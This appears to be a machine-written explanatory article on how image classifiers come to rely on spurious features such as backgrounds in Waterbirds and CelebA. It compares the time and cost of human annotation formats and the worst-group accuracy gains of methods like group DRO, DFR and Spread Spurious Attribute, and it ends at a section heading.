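# What human labels cost and how much they reduce reliance on spurious features in image classifiers

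## Spurious features and the kinds of human input used against them

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its developers train it on pictures whose class they already know. If the pictures in a class have something else in common, the classifier may rely on that instead. For example, most photographs of ducks also show water, so a network can score well by detecting water, but it then fails on a duck in a field. The water is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. The duck's body, which does define the class, is the *core feature*.

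People can supply information that class labels leave out. They can name the background, mark the part of the image that matters, or look at a visualization of what drove the network's answer and judge whether it makes sense. These kinds of input differ in how much paid time they take and how much they help.

### How standard training picks up the background

The usual test case is a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled from two older photo collections. They cut birds out of the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs and pasted them onto scenes from a collection called Places. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and everything else counts as a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training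 set, 95% of the birds in each class got the background one would expect and 5% got the other one:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Classifying the birds by background alone gives the right answer for 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures (95%) and the wrong answer for the other 240.

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to lower its average loss over the training set. The loss is a number that grows with how wrong a prediction is. In a batch of 128 pictures, about six on average break the background rule. In the other 122, the bird and the background point to the same answer, so relying on either one lowers the loss, and the network learns whichever is easier. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as simplicity bias, the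 tendency of deep networks to learn simple patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones, such as what the object is, even where both predict the label equally well.

For a much simplified two-layer network there is a theorem about this, which Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, restate. Let β<sub>c</sub> be the strength of the core feature in the input, β<sub>s</sub> the strength of the spurious feature, and α the share of training pictures in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Early in training the network learns the spurious feature fast and hardly learns the core feature if

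$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2\alpha - 1)$$

In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the bracket is 0.9, and the bird must be at least 0.97 times as "strong" as the background to stay out of this range. This threshold drops to 0.79 at α = 0.75 and to zero at an even split. Strength has no obvious measure in a real photograph, so this is a rough guide at best, but it explains why so many remedies try to even out the mix of birds and backgrounds.

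A large network can memorise the 240 exceptions, so they do not stop it from relying on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, until it classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was 60.0% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A developer who checked only the training pictures would see nothing wrong, even after splitting them by background.

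### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A *group* is the set of all images that share a class and a value of the spurious feature. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For a classifier f and a set of groups G,

$$\text{Acc}_w = \min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]$$

where |g| is the number of images in group g, and the term in the sum is 1 if the classifier gives image x its true label y and 0 if it does not. In other words: work out the accuracy in each group separately and keep the lowest.

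The Waterbirds test set holds 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds, with half of each class on each background. Suppose a classifier does as follows (the numbers of correct answers are invented):

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,255 | 2,233 | 99.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 2,255 | 1,804 | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 385 | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 642 | 610 | 95.0% |

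Worst-group accuracy is 60.0%. Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Pooling all 5,794 images gives 86.8%. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) gives the four groups equal weight and calls the result mean group accuracy, which here is 83.5%. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, which gives 97.0%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so this average would still be 96.3% if the classifier got all of them wrong. It is a fair estimate of accuracy on new images with the same mix of groups as the training set, but a poor measure of whether the classifier recognises birds.

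Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set. With the training proportions, a test set of this size would hold about 68 waterbirds on land instead of 642, too few to estimate accuracy reliably. They also balanced the validation set, the images developers use to choose training settings, and they warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier on a skewed one. They could balance both sets because they made the images themselves, whereas with real photographs someone has to find the rare cases.

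Worst-group accuracy also varies widely with ordinary training settings, even without human input, so a method's gain means little without the accuracy it started from. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with standard training run to the end, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped early. Xuan and colleagues report 62.6%, and Lee and colleagues start from a model at 28.35%. All of these are ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds.

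*AIM* (2025) describes a harder version, Waterbirds-100%, in which every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Two of the four groups therefore have no training images, so reweighting the images cannot balance the groups.

### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

A *saliency map* is a heat map over a picture, meant to show which regions most influenced the network's prediction by making them bright. Accuracy figures do not show this. Xuan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both make their maps with the method from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016).

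A convolutional network, the type that the recipe is for, turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern, say ripples or a beak, shows up at each position. Grad-CAM takes the grids of the last convolutional layer, because patterns there are closest to things a person could name and the network has not yet thrown away their position. It then computes how much the score for a class, say "waterbird", would change if the values in a grid rose slightly. This is the gradient. Averaging it over the Z positions of grid A<sup>k</sup> gives that grid a single weight for class c, whose score is y<sup>c</sup>:

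$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Finally it multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids up, and sets every negative value to zero (the ReLU function), since only evidence in favour of the class is of interest:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If the grid for ripples has a weight of 0.8 and the grid for webbed feet has a weight of 0.1, the map has a value of 0.8 where the ripples are at full strength and 0.1 where the feet are. When the map is enlarged to the size of the photograph and coloured in, the lake appears bright and the bird appears dark.

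The resulting map is coarse. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grids are 14 by 14, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and a highlight on a bird's legs easily spills into the water around them. They also tested how well the highlights locate objects by drawing a box around the largest highlighted patch in pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's top guess failed this test on 56.5% of the pictures, which includes the 30.4% of pictures where the class was already wrong. The map also shows which part of a picture mattered but not which feature of that part, so a highlight on a face could come from the smile or from the skin.

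### One picture, four questions

Imagine a gull that someone has pasted onto a bamboo forest, and an annotator who has never trained a network. The annotator could get any of these tasks:

| Format | Task | Answer | Trained model needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group label | Is the background land or water? | One option from a list | No |
| Attention map | Paint every part of the picture that belongs to the bird. | A mask over the pixels | No |
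| Bounding box | Draw the smallest rectangle that holds the whole bird. | Four numbers | No |
| Yes-no judgement | Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird? | Yes or no | Yes |

The yes-no question is worded exactly as Lee and colleagues asked it of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. To get the group label, Xuan and colleagues asked their workers to pick the most accurate description of the main background from a list.

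The answer "land", combined with the class label already in the dataset, puts the gull in the group with 56 training images. It does not indicate where the bird is in the image. Someone must also have identified backgrounds as the problem and written the list of options beforehand, and if the network relies on something else, the labels will miss it. But worst-group accuracy cannot be computed without group labels, so anyone who wants to report it needs some for the test images, whatever kind of human input they use for training.

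A painted mask marks each pixel as bird or not bird, which gives 50,176 labels for a 224 by 224 image. Nobody has to name the spurious feature, because forest, lake and boats are all marked as not bird. Some methods instead use a mask of the pixels that the network should ignore. A bounding box also shows where the bird is, but it includes some of the background, and can include a lot of it when the bird's wings are spread.

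The yes-no judgement is a single bit about whether the network's heat map highlights the bird, so it requires a trained model. After a "yes", the heat map can serve as a rough attention map that nobody had to draw. A "no" is less useful because it rules out one region without showing where the bird is. The judgements can also be reused for other models. Lee and colleagues used the judged maps of one ResNet-50 to correct ConvNeXt networks, which have a different design.

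The wording of the question and the way the picture is shown change what a "yes" means. Lee and colleagues included the word "mainly" so that a bit of highlight on a wing would not be enough for a "yes". They showed each Waterbirds picture in three versions (plain, with the low-attention parts faded out, and with the highlight in red), because people in a pilot study found that red alone hid the image. For photographs of faces they used only the faded version and asked: "Can you determine if the person in the image is smiling?" A "yes" here means that the visible part is sufficient, wherever it lies. A method called GRADIA combines two formats. It first collects yes-no judgements to find the pictures that the network got wrong or answered from the wrong region, and it also collects masks to correct the network's attention.

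### The other datasets

*CelebA* is a set of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Its 162,770 training images include 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. Women make up 94% of the blond class, while the other class is nearly balanced. Gender isn't confined to one region of a portrait, so annotators can't isolate it with a mask or box and can only mark the hair.

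*Biased CelebA* uses the same portraits, but the classifier must detect a smile, and hair colour is the spurious feature. The training set has 10,000 images of smiling people with black hair, 10,000 of unsmiling people with blond hair, and 100 of each of the other two combinations. 1% of the images therefore break the pattern, compared with 5% in Waterbirds. The test set has 2,000 images in each of the four groups. CelebA has no pixel masks, so Lee and colleagues generated their own, covering the eyes and mouth.

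*ISIC* consists of close-up photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Coloured patches often appear next to the benign lesions, so a network can learn to classify a lesion as benign based on the patch. Crowd workers cannot easily judge lesions, so Xuan and colleagues asked domain experts for the yes-no judgements on this dataset.

Xuan and colleagues also drew a dataset, *NICO*, from the larger NICO++ collection. It has eight kinds of animal in eight kinds of surroundings. Each animal has a different dominant surrounding; most of the sheep, for example, are on grass. Giving an image a group label here means choosing among eight options rather than two.

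*ImageNet-9* has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, each with 5,045 training and 450 test images. Its backgrounds are too varied to sort into groups, so the accompanying *Backgrounds Challenge* swaps them instead. Each object gets a background from another image of its own class in the Mixed-Same version of the test images, and from an image of any class in the Mixed-Rand version. The drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand measures how much the classifier depends on the background.

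The stakes are highest for chest X-rays. Ye and colleagues cite pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in scans from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Chest tubes cause a similar problem. Doctors insert them to drain the air around a collapsed lung, so a patient whose X-ray shows a tube has usually been diagnosed already. A classifier that learns to detect tubes will do well on these patients but miss untreated ones, who need the diagnosis more.

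## What one annotation costs

Most of the price of a set of labels is wages for the time people spend on the images. The rest is work that someone does once, however many images there are. In symbols,

$$C = N \cdot k \cdot t \cdot \frac{w}{3600} + F$$

where N is the number of images, k the number of judgements per image, t the time per judgement in seconds, w the hourly wage and F the fixed cost. For example, suppose one person picks the background for each of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. At 4.9 seconds an image and $10 an hour, the job takes 6.5 hours and costs $65 plus F.

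### The terms of the formula

The number of images, N, depends on the training method. Some methods need an answer for every training image. SLIM, Xuan and colleagues' method, needs yes-no judgements on only 120 Waterbirds images, which take one person nine minutes, and estimates the rest. N also includes the images for tuning and testing. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images, together more than the training set. Their group labels cost nothing, but labelling real photographs this way would add to the cost.

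Several people often label the same image so that one person's mistake does not decide the label. The makers of ImageNet showed each image to ten people. *Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) repeated the annotation of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with one person per image. This cost about $24,000, and the paper estimated that using ten people per image would cost $240,000.

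Amazon Mechanical Turk pays per task, so hourly wages there are estimates. Han and colleagues paid $1.50 for 480 images, which took a median of nine minutes, or about $10 an hour. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, paid $0.15 for ten images, or about $7.70 an hour. The total cost is higher than hours multiplied by wage. Papadopoulos and colleagues report 14.3 hours of work for one of their two datasets, which would cost $110 at that wage, but they paid $147. One image in ten was a hidden test with a known answer, and Amazon charged Han and colleagues a 20% fee. Together, these would explain the difference almost exactly, so it seems sensible to add about a third to wages when planning.

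The fixed costs of group labels include searching for the spurious feature, while those of yes-no judgements are mostly computer time for the model and its saliency maps. Every format also needs written instructions, and usually a small pilot to find out where people misread them.

Quality control is partly a fixed cost too. Papadopoulos and colleagues made workers pass a five-image test before drawing boxes. They measured quality by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The test raised the average from 75.4% to 85.7%, and the hidden test images raised it to 87.1%. Training took much longer for *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), where annotators had to draw 800 practice boxes, about 1.6 hours of work at the dataset's average speed. That time hardly matters for a very large collection, but it is a sixth of the time needed to box the whole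 Waterbirds training set.

### Group labels and yes-no judgements side by side

Xuan and colleagues ran a crowd study to compare these two formats. They randomly picked 120 images each from Waterbirds and NICO, and recruited 60 native English speakers for each task through Prolific. Nobody did both tasks, so experience with one could not affect answers on the other. For a yes-no judgement, workers saw each image next to a copy with the model's focus highlighted, and chose the more accurate of two descriptions of the highlighted region. The researchers excluded unusually fast or slow workers. They measured agreement as the share of workers who gave an image its most common answer.

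| Dataset | Task | Time per image | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group label | 4.9 ± 2.3 s | 81.9 ± 14.8% |
| Waterbirds | Yes-no judgement | 4.5 ± 1.4 s | 94.6 ± 10.5% |
| NICO | Group label | 7.9 ± 3.8 s | 70.1 ± 19.1% |
| NICO | Yes-no judgement | 5.3 ± 1.6 s | 95.1 ± 6.1% |

If the spread in the times is the standard deviation across 60 workers, the 0.4-second gap on Waterbirds could easily be chance, but the 2.6-second gap on NICO could not. Xuan and colleagues suggest that NICO's group labels took longer because workers had more backgrounds to choose from. So the yes-no format probably saves little time when there are only a few backgrounds.

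The number of options also affects agreement. Xuan and colleagues gave workers two options in the yes-no task. Their instructions for the background task mention only "the provided options", but NICO has eight kinds of surroundings. If 60 people guessed at random, the most frequent answer would get about 55% of the votes with two options and about 19% with eight.

The gap on NICO is more likely due to ambiguous backgrounds than to guessing. For example, a sheep on grass beside a lake has two defensible labels. Suppose each worker either knows the usual answer or guesses evenly among the options. Agreement of 70.1% with eight options then means that 66% knew the answer, and agreement of 95.1% with two options means that 90% did. That difference is about as large as the gap in agreement, so guessing does not explain it.

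Worker accuracy affects how many judgements each image needs. If 82% of workers label a Waterbirds background correctly, with two options and independent errors, a majority vote of three is right 91% of the time. The three votes take 14.7 seconds in total. A single yes-no judgement takes 4.5 seconds, and it would be more reliable than the vote if its 95% agreement reflected accuracy. In practice, errors are concentrated on hard images, so extra votes help less than this calculation suggests.

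However, workers can agree and still be wrong. Xuan and colleagues could have checked the group labels against the true backgrounds, which come with both datasets, but they report only agreement. Agreement on the yes-no task would also be high if most of the maps were obviously on or off the animal, even if workers disagreed about all the rest.

### Counting clicks

For medical images, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, estimate costs by counting clicks. A label for the whole image takes one click, a box takes two, and a mask takes n, which they set at 45 in their example. Let m be the number of positive images (those that show the disease), each with one abnormality, and let c be the seconds per click. The extra time compared with a plain label is

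$$\text{boxes: } mc \qquad\qquad \text{masks: } (n-1)\,mc$$

With 10,000 positive images and one second per click, boxes add 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, and masks add 440,000 seconds, or 122 hours. If a clinician earns $100 an hour, the boxes add about $280 and the masks about $12,200. The mask figure depends heavily on the number of clicks per mask. Elsewhere in the same paper, Saab and colleagues estimate around 100 clicks, which would raise the extra cost to $27,500.

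The model leaves out the time to find the abnormality. If the clinician labels the images from scratch, this time is the same for all formats, so the extra time for a box or mask doesn't change, but the ratios shrink. If finding a collapsed lung takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), a label takes 31 seconds in total, a box 32 and a mask 75. A mask then takes 2.4 times as long as a label instead of 45 times.

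But the diagnosis is often already in the patient's record, so the label is free. Whoever draws the box then has to search the image again, and at 32 seconds each, the 10,000 boxes would add $8,900 instead of $280.

One second per click is also optimistic. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds for the first click on an everyday object and 1.5 seconds for each later one. They attribute the extra second to finding the object.

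### Measured times for boxes, points, scribbles and masks

Annotators usually draw a box by clicking on one corner, dragging to the opposite one, and then adjusting the sides. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an earlier study on ImageNet pictures in which drawing a box took a median of 25.5 seconds and checking it took 9.0. If we include the boxes that checkers rejected and annotators had to redraw, the median rises to 55 seconds and the average to 117. Drawing is slow because the corners of the box usually lie outside the object, so the annotator has to imagine where the box's edges would meet.

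Their own method, *extreme clicking*, avoids this. The annotator clicks on the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost points of the object, and the computer works out the box. This took 7.0 seconds per box on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of objects. The boxes were as accurate as the original ones, and object detectors trained on either set did equally well. *The Open Images Dataset V4* reports a similar average for extreme clicking, 7.4 seconds per box, on a much larger dataset.

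Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (*What's the Point*, 2015) timed quicker kinds of marks on PASCAL VOC. Workers took a median of 2.4 seconds to click on an object and 10.9 seconds to draw a free-form squiggle on it. For full masks, the paper used the 79 seconds per object that the makers of COCO, another large photo collection, reported.

They also give totals per image: 22.1 seconds for points, 34.9 for squiggles and 239.7 for masks. For image classifiers, the times per object are a better guide. Each total includes 18.5 seconds for stating which of the 20 classes are absent, but a classifier's training images already have class labels. The mask total also covers an average of 2.8 objects, while a classifier's training images often show only one. Per object, a mask takes 33 times as long as a point, compared with 11 times in the totals per image.

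Published times for a COCO mask vary for a similar reason. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) gives 122.4 seconds, made up of 79.2 for drawing the mask, 28.8 for naming the categories and 14.4 for spotting the object. Larger objects also take longer because their outlines have more corner points, and *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (2019) estimates 108 seconds for large COCO objects. That paper's own annotators painted masks freehand, which took 136 seconds on average. Their masks were more consistent, with two people's masks of the same object overlapping by 90%, compared with about 80% for COCO outlines. The longest time, about five minutes per mask, was for an expert rater working on *COCONut* (2024).

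Benenson and Ferrari (2022), in *From colouring-in to pointillism*, asked annotators questions such as "is the point on a pumpkin?" instead of having them draw outlines. An answer took 0.8 seconds on PASCAL VOC and 1.1 seconds on the more varied Open Images. They estimate that labelling 50 points takes 75 questions, or 60 seconds per image, while drawing the outlines of all the objects takes 216 seconds. This estimate assumes one answer per question, but they put every question to two or three people. On PASCAL VOC they collected 572,000 answers for 106,000 points, or 5.4 answers per point. At that rate, 50 points take 216 seconds, as long as drawing the outlines. Since 95% of the answers were correct, one answer per question might have been enough.

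The layout of the task can affect annotation time as much as the question does. Han and colleagues showed workers 48 images on a page and asked them to click on every image of a given class, which took 1.13 seconds per image shown. Three quarters of these images were new candidates from the web, so the time per ImageNet training image was closer to six seconds. Labeling backgrounds would not require extra candidates, so asking workers to click on every water background in a page of birds might take not much more than a second per image, though this is a guess.

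Those clicks also show roughly where the object is, at no extra cost. They landed inside the object's box 82.9% of the time. In a pilot, Han and colleagues changed the cursor to a red circle and asked workers to click on the object itself. The share of clicks on the object rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, with no clear increase in time.

### Click-to-segment tools

With newer tools, the annotator clicks on an object, a network draws its outline, or mask, and the annotator corrects it with further clicks. During the data collection for *Segment Anything* (2023), the time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds as the researchers retrained their network, SAM. The 14 seconds probably understates the time for difficult objects, because the researchers encouraged annotators to go on to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds. The time rose back to 34 seconds when annotators moved on to less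 prominent objects.

*SAM 2* (2024), which handles video, reduced annotation time from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds per frame. Much of the reduction comes from carrying a mask over from one frame to the next, which does not help with unrelated photographs.

How much time a tool saves depends on the images. In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024), SAM cut annotation time by about 94% on leaf photographs with clear outlines and strong contrast, but by only 33% on chest X-rays. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), an expert geoscientist took one to three minutes to outline avalanches in a radar image by hand, and 5 to 30 seconds with a tool built on SAM. In a direct comparison on the same 25 images, the median speed-up was 60%, which is less than those ranges suggest.

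Model proposals can slow annotators down. In a video test for *SAM 3* (2025), annotators who started from the model's proposals took 40% longer than those who started from only the object's name, but found 9% more objects.

Few of these comparisons have the same people draw the same objects both ways. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of such tools, criticises a comparison of 34 seconds for a corrected mask with 108 seconds for a COCO outline. The first number is a measurement, and the second is an estimate scaled up from older data. The difference was smaller in another study in the review, where correcting by clicks took 54 seconds per image and labelling pixels took 95.

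People also differ in when they consider a mask finished. In the user study for *IMVS* (2026), a tool for medical scans, nine residents were therefore told to move on once the mask looked satisfactory, whichever method they were using. Some recent papers do not time anyone. For example, *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) assumes 4 seconds for a box and 2 seconds for each correction, and uses a computer to place the clicks. Like the click model of Saab and colleagues, this leaves out the time people need to look and decide.

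### Seconds per image

The table assumes one object per image and one judgement per object, and leaves out fixed costs.

| Input | Seconds | Images and task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no answer about one point | 0.8 to 1.1 | PASCAL VOC, Open Images: is the point on the object? | Benenson and Ferrari |
| Class label in a grid | 1.1 per image shown | ImageNet: click on all images of a class | Han and colleagues |
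| Point | 2.4 | PASCAL VOC: click on the object | Bearman and colleagues |
| Yes-no judgement | 4.5 / 5.3 | Waterbirds / NICO: what does the highlight cover? | Xuan and colleagues |
| Group label | 4.9 / 7.9 | Waterbirds / NICO: choose the background | Xuan and colleagues |
| Box, extreme clicking | 7.0 | PASCAL VOC: click on four outermost points | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Scribble | 10.9 | PASCAL VOC: draw a squiggle on the object | Bearman and colleagues |
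| Mask, click-to-segment | 14 to 34 | Varied photographs: click and correct | *Segment Anything* |
| Box, dragged corners | 25.5, or 34.5 with a check | ImageNet: draw a tight rectangle | Earlier study, cited by Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Mask, outline | 79, or 122 with naming and spotting | COCO: trace the object | *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* |
| Mask, freehand | 136 | Large objects: paint the object | *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* |
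| Mask, expert rater | About 300 | COCO images: high-quality mask | *COCONut* |

The rows come from different workers, images and years, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one format is faster than another. The interface can affect annotation time more than the format does, and a mask made with a click-to-segment tool can take less time than a box drawn by dragging corners. Budgets that assume 79 seconds per mask are probably too high for clear photographs of single objects.

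### When the annotator is an expert

If the same person would do the work in every format, the wage does not change the ranking, because it multiplies all the times equally. The ranking can change when one format needs an expert and another does not. The expert's task is cheaper only if

$$\frac{t_{\text{expert}}}{t_{\text{crowd}}} < \frac{w_{\text{crowd}}}{w_{\text{expert}}}$$

If an expert costs $100 an hour and a crowd worker costs $10, the expert's task is cheaper only if it takes less than a tenth of the time.

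In ISIC, for example, yes-no judgements about skin lesions need experts, but most people can see whether there is a coloured patch next to the lesion. Assuming the annotation times from Waterbirds, a yes-no judgement by an expert costs 12.5 cents and a group label by a crowd worker costs 1.4 cents. Even with three crowd workers per image, the group label costs a third as much as the expert's judgement, although the two formats take about the same time on birds. A crowd worker can trace the patch for about 22 cents, while an expert's box around the lesion costs 19 cents with extreme clicking and 71 cents with dragged corners.

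Higher wages also make fixed costs easier to justify. Suppose a click-to-segment tool costs $2,000 to set up (an invented figure) and cuts the time per mask from 79 to 34 seconds. It pays for itself after 16,000 masks if the annotator earns $10 an hour, but after 1,600 if the annotator is an expert earning $100 an hour. If it saves only a third of the time, as SAM did on chest X-rays, it pays for itself after about 2,700 of the expert's masks.

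## Group labels, from every training image down to none

One person can label the backgrounds of all the Waterbirds training images in a working day, at about five seconds an image. CelebA has 162,770 training images, which would take 222 hours at the same speed and cost about $2,200 at $10 an hour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use fewer group labels. On these two datasets, labelling about 1% of the images gives nearly the same worst-group accuracy as labelling all of them. Without any group labels, a classifier can lose most of the gain, because developers also use the labels to choose training settings.

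### Group DRO: labels on every training image

Standard training lowers the average loss over all images. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, lowers the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, n<sub>g</sub> for the number of training images in group g, and ℓ for the loss on one image.

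An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. They give each group a weight q<sub>g</sub> instead and shift the weights gradually. The version for batches of images, printed in *CTC-DRO* (2025), first updates the weights and then the network:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta_q L_h}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g$$

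L<sub>g</sub> is the average loss of group g in the batch, and the two η are step sizes. Suppose the four weights start out equal, η<sub>q</sub> is 0.1, and the losses are as follows (all invented):

| Group | Loss | Old weight × e<sup>0.1 × loss</sup> | Weight after one step | After ten steps with the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.2525 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 0.2708 | 0.253 | 0.246 |
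| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 0.2905 | 0.272 | 0.496 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.2551 | 0.239 | 0.135 |

In standard training, waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight because they make up 1.2% of the images. Here their weight starts at 25% and reaches 50% after ten steps. Once the network gets better at classifying them, their loss falls and the weight moves to other groups. Tracking the losses and weights adds less than 5% to the training time.

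The objective doesn't help a network that has memorised the training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where standard training did equally badly. A strong penalty on large weights raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%. Stopping early gave 86.0% and 88.3%.

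Even with the penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the group with 56 images and 0.03 for the group with 3,498, so training focuses even more on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a search over all these settings, the final worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) lists the need for strong regularisation and the need for labels as drawbacks of the method.

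Simpler uses of the same labels come close. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA by drawing each group equally often during training. A cruder option is to cut every group down to the size of the smallest and train normally on what remains, which on Waterbirds is 224 of the 4,795 images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that this still gives 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which images are in the small groups, rather than from the training method.

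### Deep feature reweighting: a few hundred labelled images

The same paper tested whether a network that relies on the background has failed to learn what birds look like. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the standard way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on images with backgrounds and 93.7% on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the first network had learned the birds almost as well. Its errors came from its last layer, which gave the background too much weight when adding up the features into a score for each class.

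*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) replaces only this layer. Developers first train the network on all the training images, without group labels. They then run a separate set of group-labelled images through it and record the 2,048 numbers that enter the last layer for each image. From this set they keep every image in the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others, which gives 4 × 133 = 532 images on the Waterbirds validation set. They use logistic regression to fit a new last layer to the numbers recorded for these images, repeat this with ten random selections, and average the results.

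DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. On Waterbirds, DFR needs group labels for the 1,199 validation images, which take 1.6 hours to label. Group DRO also needs them for the 5,994 training images, which take another 8.2 hours.

With 2,048 features and about 500 images, the new layer overfits easily, so DFR uses a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Without the penalty, accuracy fell to 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. The new layer should also be trained on images the network has not seen. Taking them from the network's training set lowered accuracy on CelebA to 80.7%, because the network's features for images it has already fitted differ from its features for new ones.

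DFR can only use features that the network already has, and on Waterbirds many of these came from ImageNet. Without ImageNet pretraining, a network with DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% on Waterbirds with DFR. DFR might therefore help much less on a small dataset of images unlike those in ImageNet, such as scans of a rare disease.

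Some features may also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains on several standard datasets.

### Spread Spurious Attribute: predicting the missing labels

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the labelled validation images to train a second network that predicts the spurious feature. This network labels the whole training set, and group DRO then uses the predicted labels.

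The second network also learns from unlabelled images, treating its own prediction as the correct label whenever it is confident enough. But a network becomes confident about common groups first, so most of the images it adds come from those groups. In a test on CelebA with 993 labelled images, only four of those used for training showed blond men. With one confidence threshold for all groups, the network trained on 45,897 images of non-blond women and 712 of blond men.

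Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) sets a separate threshold for each group, so that every group contributes about as many images as the smallest. In the CelebA test, each of the four groups then contributed between 501 and 716 images. The network's accuracy at recognising blond men as men rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

With the full validation set labelled, SSA reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. Nam and colleagues also ran group DRO with the true labels of every training image, which gave 89.2% and 88.5%. They then reduced the number of labelled images. The times below assume 4.9 seconds per label:

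| Share of validation set | Waterbirds labels | Time | Accuracy | CelebA labels | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 | 98 min | 89.0% | 19,867 | 27 h | 89.8% |
| 20% | 240 | 20 min | 88.9% | 3,973 | 5.4 h | 88.9% |
| 10% | 120 | 10 min | 88.9% | 1,987 | 2.7 h | 90.0% |
| 5% | 60 | 5 min | 87.1% | 993 | 81 min | 86.7% |

Accuracy hardly changes until 5%, where it drops by two or three points. The CelebA columns are the better guide for real projects because the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds. Even 60 of its images include six or seven waterbirds on land, while 60 images with the training set's mix would include fewer than one on average.

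### How many images of the worst group are enough

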